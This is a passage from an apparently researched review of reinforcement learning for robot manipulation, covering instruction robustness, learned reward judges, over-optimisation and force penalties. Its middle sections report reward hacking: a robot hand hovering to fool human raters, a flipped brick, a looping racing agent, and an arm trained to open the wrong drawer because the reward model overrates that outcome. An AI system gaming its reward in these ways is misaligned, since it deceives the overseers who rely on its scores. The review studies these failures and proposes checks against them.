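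This raised average success from 36% to 59% with swapped objects and from 21% to 28% with changed tasks, when combined with a training procedure that processes each original and its counterpart in the same update. The new scenes also had to look different from the originals in the robot's camera images. In a preliminary version for one group of tasks, front-to-back mirroring left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, so the policy had few visual cues for which movement to make. Success in the usual scenes fell from 94% to 24%.

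On a real arm, the researchers compared training on 400 demonstrations in a single layout with training on 400 spread over four layouts. When objects were in positions that neither set contained, using four layouts raised success from 3 of 40 trials to 30, and paired training raised it to 35. Success in the familiar layout fell slightly, from 40 of 40 trials to 37.

The added demonstrations helped only with what they varied. In one group of simulated tasks, they varied where the destinations were, but every instruction still asked for a bowl. After training, the robot wrongly completed the old placement in 3 of 30 trials with a new destination, down from 29 of 30. But when the instruction named a different object, the robot still picked up the bowl.

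### Adding RL with the original instructions

LIBERO-Plus tested one RL-trained policy, RIPT-VLA, which started as OpenVLA-OFT and was trained further with a reward of 1 or 0. The two were almost equally fragile. When the objects' layout changed, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 77.1% of the time and RIPT-VLA 76.5%. When the arm started in a different pose, they succeeded 37.2% and 36.7% of the time. OpenVLA-OFT already scored 97.1% in the usual scenes, so RL had little room to improve it there.

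Chen and colleagues took an imitation-trained $\pi_{0.5}$ and continued training it with PPO, rewarding success on the original instructions and scenes. Its success rate during training rose from about 80% to 88%, but every score with swapped objects or changed tasks stayed within four points of its starting value.

This partly answers a question that the MIDAS experiments left open, because here the starting policy did have some success with swapped objects. It kept that success:

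| LIBERO group, objects swapped | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Varied positions | 55.4% | 55.4% |
| Varied objects | 23.8% | 22.4% |
| Varied goals | 40.2% | 40.4% |
| Long tasks | 15.2% | 16.0% |

RL did some harm, however, when Chen and colleagues also applied it to two policies trained with the mirrored demonstrations. When objects were swapped, both policies still did better than the ordinary policy, but they lost some of their advantage on long tasks. Each policy had only one training run of moderate length, so longer training on fixed instructions might do more damage.

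### Rewarding obedience

RL could instead pay the robot for following the instruction. Yardımcı (2026), in *Heed*, proposes to do this by changing the instruction during an attempt and rewarding only the task that the robot has most recently been asked to do. The reward at each step is

$$r_t = r_{\text{task}} + 0.5\, r_{\text{obey}}$$

The term $r_{\text{obey}}$ is 1 at the moment the robot fulfils its current instruction, and $r_{\text{task}}$ is 1 if the last instruction is fulfilled at the end of the attempt. Suppose the robot is reaching for the charger when the instruction changes to the cable. Plugging in the cable earns 1.5 in total before discounting, and plugging in the charger earns nothing. If the robot plugs in the charger first and then the cable, it still earns 1.5, so only discounting or a time limit discourages the detour.

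The design switches instructions partway through the first task, at 40% and 70% of its usual duration. Some new instructions name another task, and others tell the robot not to do something, to do two things in order, or to undo what it has just done. This variety is meant to stop the policy from learning to respond only to an object's name.

Yardımcı has so far reported only tests run before this RL training, so it is still only a hypothesis that the reward will make robots follow instructions more reliably. Those tests confirm that the habit is strong. When the instruction changed to another feasible task, GR00T N1.7 completed the new task in 96 of 2,160 episodes, and in 44 of those it finished the old task first. $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the new task in 18 of 2,160 episodes, although it succeeded in 561 of 630 when the instruction stayed the same.

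Such low rates could make the reward hard to learn from, since a policy that almost never follows a switch will rarely receive it. Switching the instruction earlier might help. When it changed after only 10% of the usual duration, GR00T N1.7 completed only the new task in 123 of 360 episodes. MIDAS began learning some tasks from similarly low success rates, so learning from the later switches may also be possible. But the proposed training updates only the part of the network that generates actions and leaves the vision-language model frozen. Yardımcı acknowledges that if the reward fails, the connection from text to action may need to change.

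A real robot also needs some way to judge whether the instruction has been fulfilled, which a simulator can check directly. Yardımcı tested a vision-language model as the judge on final camera images from 100 successful and 100 failed episodes. In pairwise comparisons, the model scored the successful episode higher only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A shortened version of the model reached 62%, which was still too unreliable to supply the reward.

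## When the score rewards the wrong outcome

Yardımcı tried a vision-language model as a judge, but it did little better than guessing, so a policy trained on its scores would probably have learned little. A more accurate judge can do more harm if its errors consistently favour one wrong behaviour, because RL makes high-scoring actions more likely whether or not the scores are correct.

### A hovering hand and an upside-down brick

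Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots without a hand-written reward. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A reward model learned to predict these choices. If it gives the two clips total rewards of $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

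$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. The policy meanwhile learned to raise the predicted reward.

In one of the team's tasks, a robot hand had to grasp an object. The human judges saw the scene from a single angle, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The reward model had learned the judges' preferences well enough, but the judges mistook hovering for grasping. More comparisons from the same angle would have repeated the mistake, so the team added visual cues that made depth easier to see. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the case in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 surprises from AI research.

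A reward can also fail when every measurement is exact. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. Learning from a single reward for the finished stack is slow, so they added shaping rewards, which are smaller rewards for intermediate steps such as grasping and lifting. One version rewarded the height of the brick's underside. The arm learned to flip the brick over instead of lifting it, because flipping also raises the underside.

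Shaping rewards often cause this problem because they reinforce something other than the result. Dharna and colleagues also describe an agent in a boat-racing game that circled a lagoon, hitting targets that kept reappearing. It scored about 20% more than human players but never finished the race. The charger robot's single reward for a completed insertion leaves much less room for such behaviour.

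Collecting new feedback during training can help. Christiano and colleagues found that gathering comparisons throughout training stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. When the robot starts doing something the model overrates, people see clips of it and mark it down. Wu and colleagues' conveyor robot also did better when they updated its reward model between rounds. But the hovering hand fooled judges who were giving feedback during training, so the method depends on people recognising the fault.

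### How far a learned score can be pushed

The standard measurements of over-optimisation come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, to imitate the gold model, then trained a language model to score well on the proxy. Because the gold model could score any answer, they could track the true score throughout.

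The gold score first rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained and the original model, the gain in gold score for RL follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy's size and on how much data it learned from. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The gain is back to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$, which is about 2.7 times as far, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. Beyond that point, the model is worse than before training, although its proxy score has improved.

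Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted their data about as well as this formula, so the rise and fall is better established than its exact shape.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term over-optimisation only for the part of the curve where the true score falls as the proxy score rises. A robotics team could guard against this by measuring real task success during training and stopping when it began to fall. But a robot can also learn a wrong behaviour while its success rate is still rising, and this check would not detect it.

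### Judges that watch robot videos

Two reward models from 2026 are meant to work across many robots and tasks. Both are vision-language models that score an attempt using a video of it and the instruction.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model in *RoboReward* to rate progress from 1 to 5. Most recorded robot data show successes, so they created failures by cutting videos short and by pairing successful videos with instructions that the robot doesn't fulfil or only nearly fulfils. They tested 22 vision-language models on about 2,800 attempts with scores that people had checked. No model did well across all tasks, but their eight-billion-parameter model, RoboReward-8B, outperformed much larger ones.

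In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. For each video frame, the model estimates how far the task has progressed and the probability that the robot has succeeded. They also trained it to pick the better of two attempts, which let them use failed attempts that nobody had scored. Some training pairs showed two different tasks, and the video that didn't match the instruction got a progress score of zero.

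These judges can be useful. Liang and colleagues used Robometer as the reward for DSRL on a real arm running the VLA $\pi_0$, and success rose from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes of practice. With RoboReward as the judge, success reached only 55%. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

Lee and colleagues also give a reason to trust accuracy tests. They trained policies on three simulated tasks using reward models of varying quality, and found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts and the final success of the policy trained with it. But they compared only the policies' success, so the result does not show which failures remained.

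### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the HIL-SERL team, counted the failures by type. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The drawer above it was already partly open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the arm pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. In most other failures, the arm made little progress on anything.

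The starting policy was a diffusion policy trained on 167 demonstrations. The researchers trained its entire action-generating network with PPO for 40 rounds of 126 attempts, using Robometer's estimate of success at the end of each attempt as the only reward. They repeated the training five times. Five control runs differed only in the reward, which was the distance the middle drawer had opened according to the simulator, capped at the required 54 mm. The researchers tested every policy from the same 512 starting conditions and classified the outcomes using the simulator's record, which the reward models never received.

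The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the average changes in percentage points.

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, as its developers use it for RL | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's completion signal | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

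Training with Robometer as the reward raised success from 17% to 27%, but it also raised the rate at which the arm opened the wrong drawer from one attempt in seven to one in four. A team that measured only success would probably have thought the training had worked. With the true completion signal as the reward, success rose at least as much, and the small change in wrong-drawer failures was within the margin of error. Only the reward differed, so it caused the extra failures. Three more runs with each reward confirmed the result.

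The third row uses the method that Liang and colleagues recommend, which rewards estimated progress at every step and treats the attempt as finished once Robometer's success estimate exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-drawer failures passed that threshold, compared with 73% of real successes. Robometer therefore has the same fault that its developers found in RoboReward.

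*CriticHack* then tested the policies, without further training, on a real arm and a cabinet built to match the simulation, with 120 trials per condition. Wrong-drawer failures occurred in 8.3% of trials with the starting policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the completion signal. The 14.2-point difference between the two rewards has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the completion signal. These gains are less certain, because there were too few trials to distinguish the smaller one from chance.

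In a second set of simulated runs, with another cabinet layout and another starting policy, most of the new wrong-drawer failures came from attempts that had previously failed in other ways. Over five Robometer runs, 189 such attempts became wrong-drawer failures and 302 became successes. Another 45 wrong-drawer failures had previously been successes, and 50 attempts went from wrong-drawer failure to success. The arm still failed in other ways in nearly half of its attempts, but where training changed the outcome, it had mostly gone from achieving little to opening a drawer, sometimes the wrong one. Depending on the job, an arm that empties the wrong drawer may cause more trouble than one that stalls beside the cabinet.

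### Why the judge looked accurate

A common test of a reward model is its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 with all failures included, but 0.539, barely better than guessing, when the failures were restricted to wrong-drawer ones.

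Both figures can be right because the overall one is a weighted average. Let $A_{\text{wrong}}$ be the AUROC of successes against wrong-drawer failures alone, $A_{\text{other}}$ the AUROC of successes against the remaining failures, and $w$ the fraction of all failures that involve the wrong drawer. Then

$$A_{\text{overall}} = w\,A_{\text{wrong}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{other}}$$

The starting policy failed in 424 of 512 attempts, and 72 of those failures involved the wrong drawer, so $w$ is 0.17. Robometer separated successes from the wrong-drawer failures with an AUROC of 0.539, and from the other 352 failures with an AUROC of 0.914. The overall AUROC is the weighted average, 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914, or 0.850. It would still have been 0.76 if Robometer had ranked every wrong-drawer failure above every success.

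On the second cabinet layout, Robometer tended to score wrong-drawer failures higher than successes. The AUROC between successes and these failures was 0.372 across nearly 21,000 attempts by the starting policy and by policies at several stages of training. Of the 16 attempts Robometer scored highest, 13 were wrong-drawer failures. The overall AUROC was still 0.813.

To test how the instruction affected Robometer's scores, *CriticHack* rescored stored videos from the first layout with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, the average score for every type of outcome fell below 0.02. When it was to open the top drawer, videos in which the arm had opened the middle drawer still averaged 0.75, against 0.60 for those in which it had failed at the middle drawer and opened the top one. Robometer distinguished opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but it did not use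 the word that specified which drawer. RoboReward-8B made the same error. Many of the policies in the previous section had also learned to use an instruction mainly as a label for a familiar task, so these reward models might be used to train robots that have the same weakness.

Both reward models had seen mismatched instructions during training. Robometer's examples came from pairs of different tasks, which probably differed in much more than the target object, so the model could often spot the mismatch without checking which object the instruction named. *CriticHack* recommends adding examples in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene. This is sensible but the paper doesn't test it, and RoboReward's training had already included near-miss instructions for the same video.

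### Why both outcomes rise together

Robometer scored wrong-drawer failures slightly lower than successes, averaging 0.61 against 0.64. The average over all attempts was only 0.32, because the many other failures scored so low. Both outcomes scored far above this average, so training made both more common.

The optimum under a KL penalty weights each outcome's starting share by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the outcome's score. The example here uses the real starting shares, but the scores and $\beta$ are invented. A success scores 0.6, a wrong-drawer failure 0.55 and any other failure 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.3.

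| Outcome | Starting share | Illustrative score | $e^{r/0.3}$ | Share × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.60 | 7.39 | 1.27 | 36% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.55 | 6.25 | 0.88 | 25% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.20 | 1.95 | 1.34 | 38% |

The success rate doubles and the wrong-drawer rate nearly doubles, both at the expense of the other failures.

When the anchor is strong, so that training changes the policy only slightly, there is a simple rule for the direction of change. For an outcome $c$ with share $p(c)$,

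$$\frac{\partial \log p(c)}{\partial (1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r]$$

An outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average of all attempts. In the example, the wrong drawer averages 0.55 and all attempts average 0.32, so the wrong drawer becomes more common.

With a weaker anchor, the result depends on which of the two top scores is higher. The next table shows the same calculation for smaller values of $\beta$, first with the wrong drawer scoring 0.55 and then with it scoring 0.65, slightly more than a success scores.

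| $\beta$ | Success (wrong drawer scores 0.55) | Wrong drawer | Success (wrong drawer scores 0.65) | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17% | 14% | 17% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 36% | 25% | 33% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 32% | 41% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 23% | 31% | 69% |
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 1% | 99% |

If successes score higher than wrong-drawer failures, those failures increase at first and then disappear, because once the policy usually succeeds, their score of 0.55 is below average. If wrong-drawer failures score higher, success climbs to about 41% and then collapses, much like the curve that Gao and colleagues measured. The success rate rises similarly in both cases until the collapse begins. The calculation gives every attempt with the same outcome the same score. Real scores vary, and under strong optimisation the result depends on which outcome receives the highest individual scores.

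The collapse did occur in a simpler experiment, in which *CriticHack* left the policy unchanged and trained only a selector that chose one of 24 fixed noise inputs, somewhat as DSRL does. In two such runs with Robometer and the training method GRPO, successes fell from 12 and 10 out of 64 to 4 in each run, and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 and 14 to more than 50. Wrong-object failures increased in 11 of 20 runs with this kind of selector, covering two tasks and two reward models. They increased in none of the six drawer runs with the other reward model, LIV. Since a faulty reward doesn't always produce this effect, it helps to know in advance when it will.

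### A prediction about coloured cubes

The rule needs only the starting policy's attempts and their scores, so researchers can apply it before training. *CriticHack* does this for a second simulated task, in which the arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube lay nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so stacking the decoy took the place of stacking the red cube. The score for stacking the decoy therefore had to be compared with the score for stacking the red cube, not with the average score of all attempts.

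Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with a cube from the second of the two positions. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, position affected the score more than which cube was used. The researchers therefore predicted that training would lead to more wrong stacks only if the near-red decoy was in the second position.

| Placement | Prediction | Wrong stacks before | Wrong stacks after |
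|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Near-red decoy first, target second | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Target first, decoy either near-red or blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions held, with three training runs for each. Rewarding true success in the first placement eliminated wrong stacks, so the mistake was avoidable in this task. In the third placement, Robometer gave blue decoys much lower scores. Because the policy made one choice of position for both kinds of decoy, these lower scores were enough to favour the target's position.

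In the second placement, task success rose to 88%, but swapping the two cubes reversed the result. The reward had favoured the position where the target happened to be, so the 88% did not show that Robometer recognises the right cube. A specialist that always practises with the same layout could pass every test for the same reason, until someone changes the layout.

### Checking the reward before training

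The same comparison can be used as a routine check. A team collects one batch of attempts from the starting policy, labels each as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores it with the proposed reward. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training is likely to make them more common. The check took 120 to 512 attempts in these experiments, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On a real robot, a person can label the attempts from video.

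The check's predictions were correct in all nine main studies, and seven of them were made before training. On videos of the real arm's starting policy, Robometer's scores averaged 0.59 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.10 across all attempts. The check would therefore have predicted the increase in these failures seen on that arm.

The check works only for wrong outcomes that someone has thought to label and that the starting policy produces at least occasionally. Flipped bricks, for example, could be labelled only because the untrained arm sometimes flipped one. The rule is also most accurate for the first effects of training, because a network with millions of adjustable weights can learn behaviour it never showed before. Still, the researchers reweighted the starting policy's drawer attempts until the average score had risen as much as it did in training, and the calculation gave a 9.7-point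 increase in success, compared with a measured 10.0, and a 7.2-point increase in wrong-drawer failures, compared with a measured 10.2.

The drawer policy was also weak, so training had many low-scoring failures to replace. When a policy already succeeds 95% of the time, its average score is close to a success's score, so training would make a wrong outcome that scores even slightly lower rarer. The danger at that stage comes from wrong outcomes that score higher than successes.

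### Putting the other drawers back

Stopping training early reduces the harm only by giving up much of the benefit. In the second cabinet layout, *CriticHack* tested the Robometer policies after every ten rounds. Success had risen by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and finally 8.4 points, and wrong-drawer failures by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8. A stronger anchor should involve the same trade-off.

The proposed repair changes the images that the reward model scores. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the video frames again and passes them to the same reward model. If the arm opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new frames show both drawers shut. On the starting policy's attempts, this cut the average score for wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Successes still scored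 0.61.

Training on these scores raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points. Both changes were almost the same as with the simulator's own completion signal. In the cube placement where Robometer had raised wrong stacks to 69%, the policy made no wrong stacks after training, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the new drawer policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores. The two groups had about the same success rate.

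Several simpler ideas failed. Rendering the frames again without moving the objects back did not fix the problem, so the reset itself is necessary. The researchers also tried withholding the reward whenever an object not named in the instruction had moved by more than a millimetre. But 85 of the starting policy's 88 successful attempts had moved another drawer by that much, and training on this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction made the ranking worse, because successes scored higher than wrong-drawer failures on the top-drawer instruction too.

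Re-rendering needs a simulator that can reset individual objects, and someone must specify which objects the instruction names. It also removes only the credit for moving the wrong object, so it would not help with a plug that merely covers its socket in the image, or with an insertion that is correct but too forceful. Where labels are practical to collect, a small classifier can be trained on known outcomes instead. In the second layout, a classifier trained on 384 labelled drawer attempts raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures. Multiplying its output by the score from Robometer, the large reward model, brought no further improvement on this task.

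### Cheap judges and credible judges

The labels and the simulator's record are hard to fool but not always available. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and found a general trade-off between availability (how early and often judgements can be made, and how few resources they take) and credibility (how much a high score reveals about the task).

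People are usually the most credible judges, but consulting them takes a lot of effort, and the hovering hand shows that they can be wrong too. A written rule, such as whether the drawer is open by 54 mm, is very easy to apply in a simulator, where every position is available exactly. On a real robot, cameras can only estimate those positions. Learned reward models can score any video at any moment, but their reliability depends on their training data. The easiest signals to obtain come from the policy itself, such as its uncertainty. They mainly indicate whether a situation is familiar, so they may miss a familiar kind of failure.

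How credible a judge needs to be depends on its use. Wan and colleagues note that when a team uses scores to select demonstrations or rank finished policies, the judge's errors tend to average out because nothing searches for them. Training does search for them, so RL can turn a rare behaviour that the judge overrates into a common one. The same applies to a judge that decides during operation whether the robot may carry out an action.

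There are few measurements of how easily robot policies can exploit the reward models that judge them. Every accuracy figure and training gain in the survey comes from attempts that nobody had optimised to fool the reward model. Developers report on the robustness of their own reward models, but no shared benchmark compares them. *CriticHack*, which appeared after the survey's cutoff of early July 2026, measures exploitability for a few reward models on two tasks, but most reward models for robots still have no such measurements.

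Wan and colleagues propose a test that any team could run. It scores the first and last versions of a policy twice, once with the reward model used in training and once with a panel of judges that played no part in it, and then computes

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{training}}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that the panel confirms the improvement, and a ratio near 0 means that the improvement appears only in the training judge's scores. If the training score rose by 0.20 and the panel's by 0.05, the panel would confirm a quarter of the gain. They also recommend reporting false successes separately from false failures, and remeasuring the judge's errors on the final policy's attempts, since training changes what the judge has to assess.

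The panel needs judges that do not share the training judge's blind spot. The drawer experiments accidentally show why, because the researchers also used Robometer to score the policies they had trained on RoboReward-8B. Robometer's average score for these policies rose by 0.057, so a panel consisting only of Robometer would have reported an improvement. Task success did rise by 5.9 points, but wrong-drawer failures rose by 11.6 points, and Robometer barely detects those. Adding more vision-language models with the same weakness would make the panel's verdict seem more reliable than it was. A person checking which drawer had moved in a few dozen videos from before and after training would have been much more likely to notice the problem.

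## Speed, force and changing hardware

A reward can correctly register that a plug is in but leave out the excessive force the robot used to insert it. The robot may also rely on motors or grippers whose behaviour will change after training.

### What a faster success is worth

Because the return is discounted, RL can favour speed over reliability. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a reward of 1 for insertion is worth 0.605 at step 50 and 0.366 at step 100. Suppose a slow policy always succeeds at step 100, while a fast one succeeds at step 50 in 61% of attempts and otherwise gets no reward. The fast policy has the higher expected return, 0.61 × 0.605, or 0.369. In general, a policy that saves $n$ steps has a higher expected return than a slower, perfectly reliable one if its success rate exceeds $\gamma^n$.

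| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Success rate above which saving 50 steps pays |
|---|---|
| 0.97 | 22% |
| 0.99 | 61% |
| 0.999 | 95% |
| 0.9999 | 99.5% |

The two policies would rank differently in a factory. If the careful policy takes two seconds per attempt and the hasty one takes one, but a worker needs 30 seconds to clear each failure, the careful policy completes a plug every two seconds and the hasty one every 21.

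The example shows that the return permits this outcome, not that the outcome is common. RL Token and HIL-SERL policies became faster without becoming less reliable, because fumbling both slows a policy and makes it fail more often. Speed and reliability conflict once a policy is already good and can only get faster by taking risks.

A penalty for every step creates similar pressure. Wang, Li and colleagues, whose connector experiments in *Learning to Leverage Compliance* (2026) also measured contact forces, subtract 0.01 per step and end an attempt at success or after 150 steps. Leaving aside their discount factor, a success at step 100 earns 1 − 1 = 0. A policy that succeeds at step 50 with probability $p$ and otherwise runs out of time earns

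$$0.5\,p - 1.5\,(1-p) = 2p - 1.5$$

which is above 0 if $p$ exceeds 75%. If a failure could end the attempt early, the penalty might even reward giving up. A success at step 120 would earn −0.2, but dropping the part at step 10 would earn −0.1. RECAP's large extra penalty for failure removes that incentive.

### Why full power can be optimal

The fastest way to move an arm between two points, with a fixed limit on acceleration, is to accelerate fully for half the distance and brake fully for the rest. Engineers call this switching between extremes bang-bang control. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* why reinforcement learning often produces it too.

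Suppose a command $a$ can range from −1 to 1 and affects the robot's motion in proportion to its size. Optimal control theory then says that the best command at each moment maximises

$$\lambda a - c(a)$$

where $\lambda$ measures how much a slightly larger command would add to future reward, and $c(a)$ is the cost of the command itself. Without a cost, the expression is a straight line, so its highest point lies at one end of the range.

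| $\lambda$ | Best command, no cost | Cost $\lvert a \rvert$ | Cost $a^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| −0.2 | −1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| −1.5 | −1 | −1 | −0.75 |

The situation barely changes between the second and third rows, but the command without a penalty switches from full power forwards to full power backwards. A squared penalty makes the change gradual.

Seyde and colleagues tested four RL algorithms on simulated walking, running and balancing tasks. Ordinary policies, which could choose any command in the range, often settled on the extremes when the reward didn't penalise large commands. Policies trained with only the two extremes available performed about as well on most tasks. They did worse when the reward penalised large commands, because they couldn't use small ones to keep a pole balanced.

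A simulated robot's inertia smooths out switching between extreme commands, and its parts don't wear out. On a real robot, the same commands can strain gears and shake the gripper. This applies most directly to policies that command force or torque. RL Token's policy commands movements and is kept close to the VLA's proposals, so it has less freedom to switch between extremes.

### Measured force, jerk and damage

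The most striking record of damage is in *Models Matter* (Voigt and Haddadin, 2026). The study used 22 robot arms to learn 22 insertion tasks, including USB plugs, padlock keys and mains plugs, with the RL methods PPO and SAC. Each task had three runs of 500 attempts. Scaling the policies' force commands to a physically meaningful range raised the average success rate for the better algorithm on each task from 7.5% to 27.0%, but the robots damaged or destroyed 26 parts under SAC and 31 under PPO, or roughly one per thousand attempts. The next version with force commands caused so much damage that Voigt and Haddadin did not run it on all the tasks.

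Their own method divides an insertion into designed phases, limits contact forces through the controller and learns only 33 parameters. It solved all 22 tasks with no damage beyond normal wear. They conclude that learning needs this kind of physical structure, whether designers supply it or the system acquires it. The comparison puts RL at a disadvantage, though, because 500 attempts are few for policies that learn without HIL-SERL's human corrections. It also counts damage during learning, so it doesn't show how roughly a successful policy would handle parts once trained.

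Finished policies can also push hard. In *From Reach to Insert* (2026), Meng, Huang and colleagues trained an arm to insert metal pegs with 0.05 mm of clearance, about half the thickness of a sheet of paper. Imitation alone failed in all 75 trials. Adding RL with a reward of 1 or 0 raised the success rate to 52%, but the contact force fluctuated by more than 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5 kg bag. The researchers then fed touch-sensor readings to the critic and drew training data more evenly from different grips. The success rate rose to 67%, and the force fluctuated by at most 20 newtons.

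The reward still had no force term. A likely explanation is that a hard, misaligned contact often leads to a jam, and a critic that can sense the contact can give it a low score. This works only for force that endangers the insertion, so force that merely wears out the socket after 10,000 insertions doesn't affect the score.

Wang and colleagues compared their method, LeCo, with two RL methods, HIL-SERL and ConRFT, on four real connector tasks. The table gives successes and the average peak force in successful trials.

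| Task | HIL-SERL | ConRFT | LeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation connector | 14/20, 12.0 N | 17/20, 10.7 N | 19/20, 7.8 N |
| Power connector, insertion | 26/30, 7.9 N | 30/30, 7.3 N | 30/30, 6.2 N |
| Power connector, side joint | 4/20, 12.9 N | 13/20, 12.4 N | 17/20, 7.4 N |
| Motherboard power connector | 22/30, 9.0 N | 18/30, 9.1 N | 28/30, 6.5 N |

LeCo adds an admittance controller, which makes the arm yield when something pushes back, and penalises the policy for pushing against that yielding. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues trained a version on the aviation connector with the controller but without the penalties. Its median peak sideways force over all attempts was 3.4 newtons, almost the same as LeCo's 3.3, so the controller probably accounts for most of the lower peaks. The penalties reduced prolonged pushing: with them, the median force accumulated over an attempt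 fell from 5.2 to 3.6 newton-seconds, and the level exceeded by the worst tenth of attempts fell from 41.9 to 6.9.

Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, is a common measure of how abruptly a robot moves. *SmoothVLA* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured it for OpenVLA on simulated LIBERO tasks. Average jerk was 0.374 after imitation and 0.402 after RL, about 7% higher. *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026) compared two RL methods on a real robot placing an orange. The method that adjusted the policy's internal representation produced 47% less jerk than the one that corrected its actions directly, at a similar average speed. The choice of RL method can therefore affect jerk more than the decision to use RL.

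Such measurements are still rare, especially comparisons of contact force before and after RL on the same policy. Imitation can also produce excessive force. In *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter* (2025), a robot trained by imitation without force sensing failed to react to large contact forces 412 times in 40 trials, compared with 22 times for a version with force sensing.

### Paying for gentler movement

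The direct remedy is to include the missing cost in the reward. A force penalty usually starts near a limit, so that ordinary contact remains free. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026) uses a squared penalty of this kind, which one can write as

$$\text{penalty} = \left[\max\left(0,\; \frac{F}{F_{\max}} - \rho\right)\right]^2$$

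With a limit $F_{\max}$ of 20 newtons and a $\rho$ of 0.8, the penalty is zero up to 16 newtons, 0.04 at 20 and 0.49 at 30. A weight determines how much the penalty counts against task success.

A fixed limit doesn't suit every part, since some connectors only snap into place under a firm push. *FORGE* (Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives the policy the maximum allowed force as an input and penalises it in simulation for exceeding that value. An operator can then choose a lower limit for a fragile part without retraining. The policy also predicts whether it has succeeded, which lets the system adjust the limit automatically. The policy can still exceed the limit, because it has only learned to stay below it.

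SmoothVLA, the method by Li, Shi and colleagues, penalises jerk but only in successful attempts:

$$R = \text{success} \times (1 - 0.2 \times \text{average jerk})$$

A success with an average jerk of 0.4 receives a reward of 0.92, and a failure receives 0 however smooth it was. The rewards for smooth and jerky successes differ only slightly, but GRPO rescales rewards within each group of attempts, so if every attempt in a group succeeds, smoothness alone determines which ones training reinforces. Jerk was 13.8% lower than with standard RL.

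Making the penalty conditional on success also avoids a problem that Seyde and colleagues demonstrated. When success was rare and every large command incurred a penalty, their ordinary policies learned to do almost nothing, because that avoided the penalty. Policies restricted to full power learned the tasks, because they couldn't hold still to avoid it. In other tests, penalties on large or rapidly changing commands made walking smoother, but robustness improved only slightly and the simulated four-legged robot scored lower on its original task.

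Designers can also filter the commands after the policy has chosen them. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) warns that filtering greatly slows the response to disturbances. A strong filter removes the quick correction needed when a plug suddenly slips.

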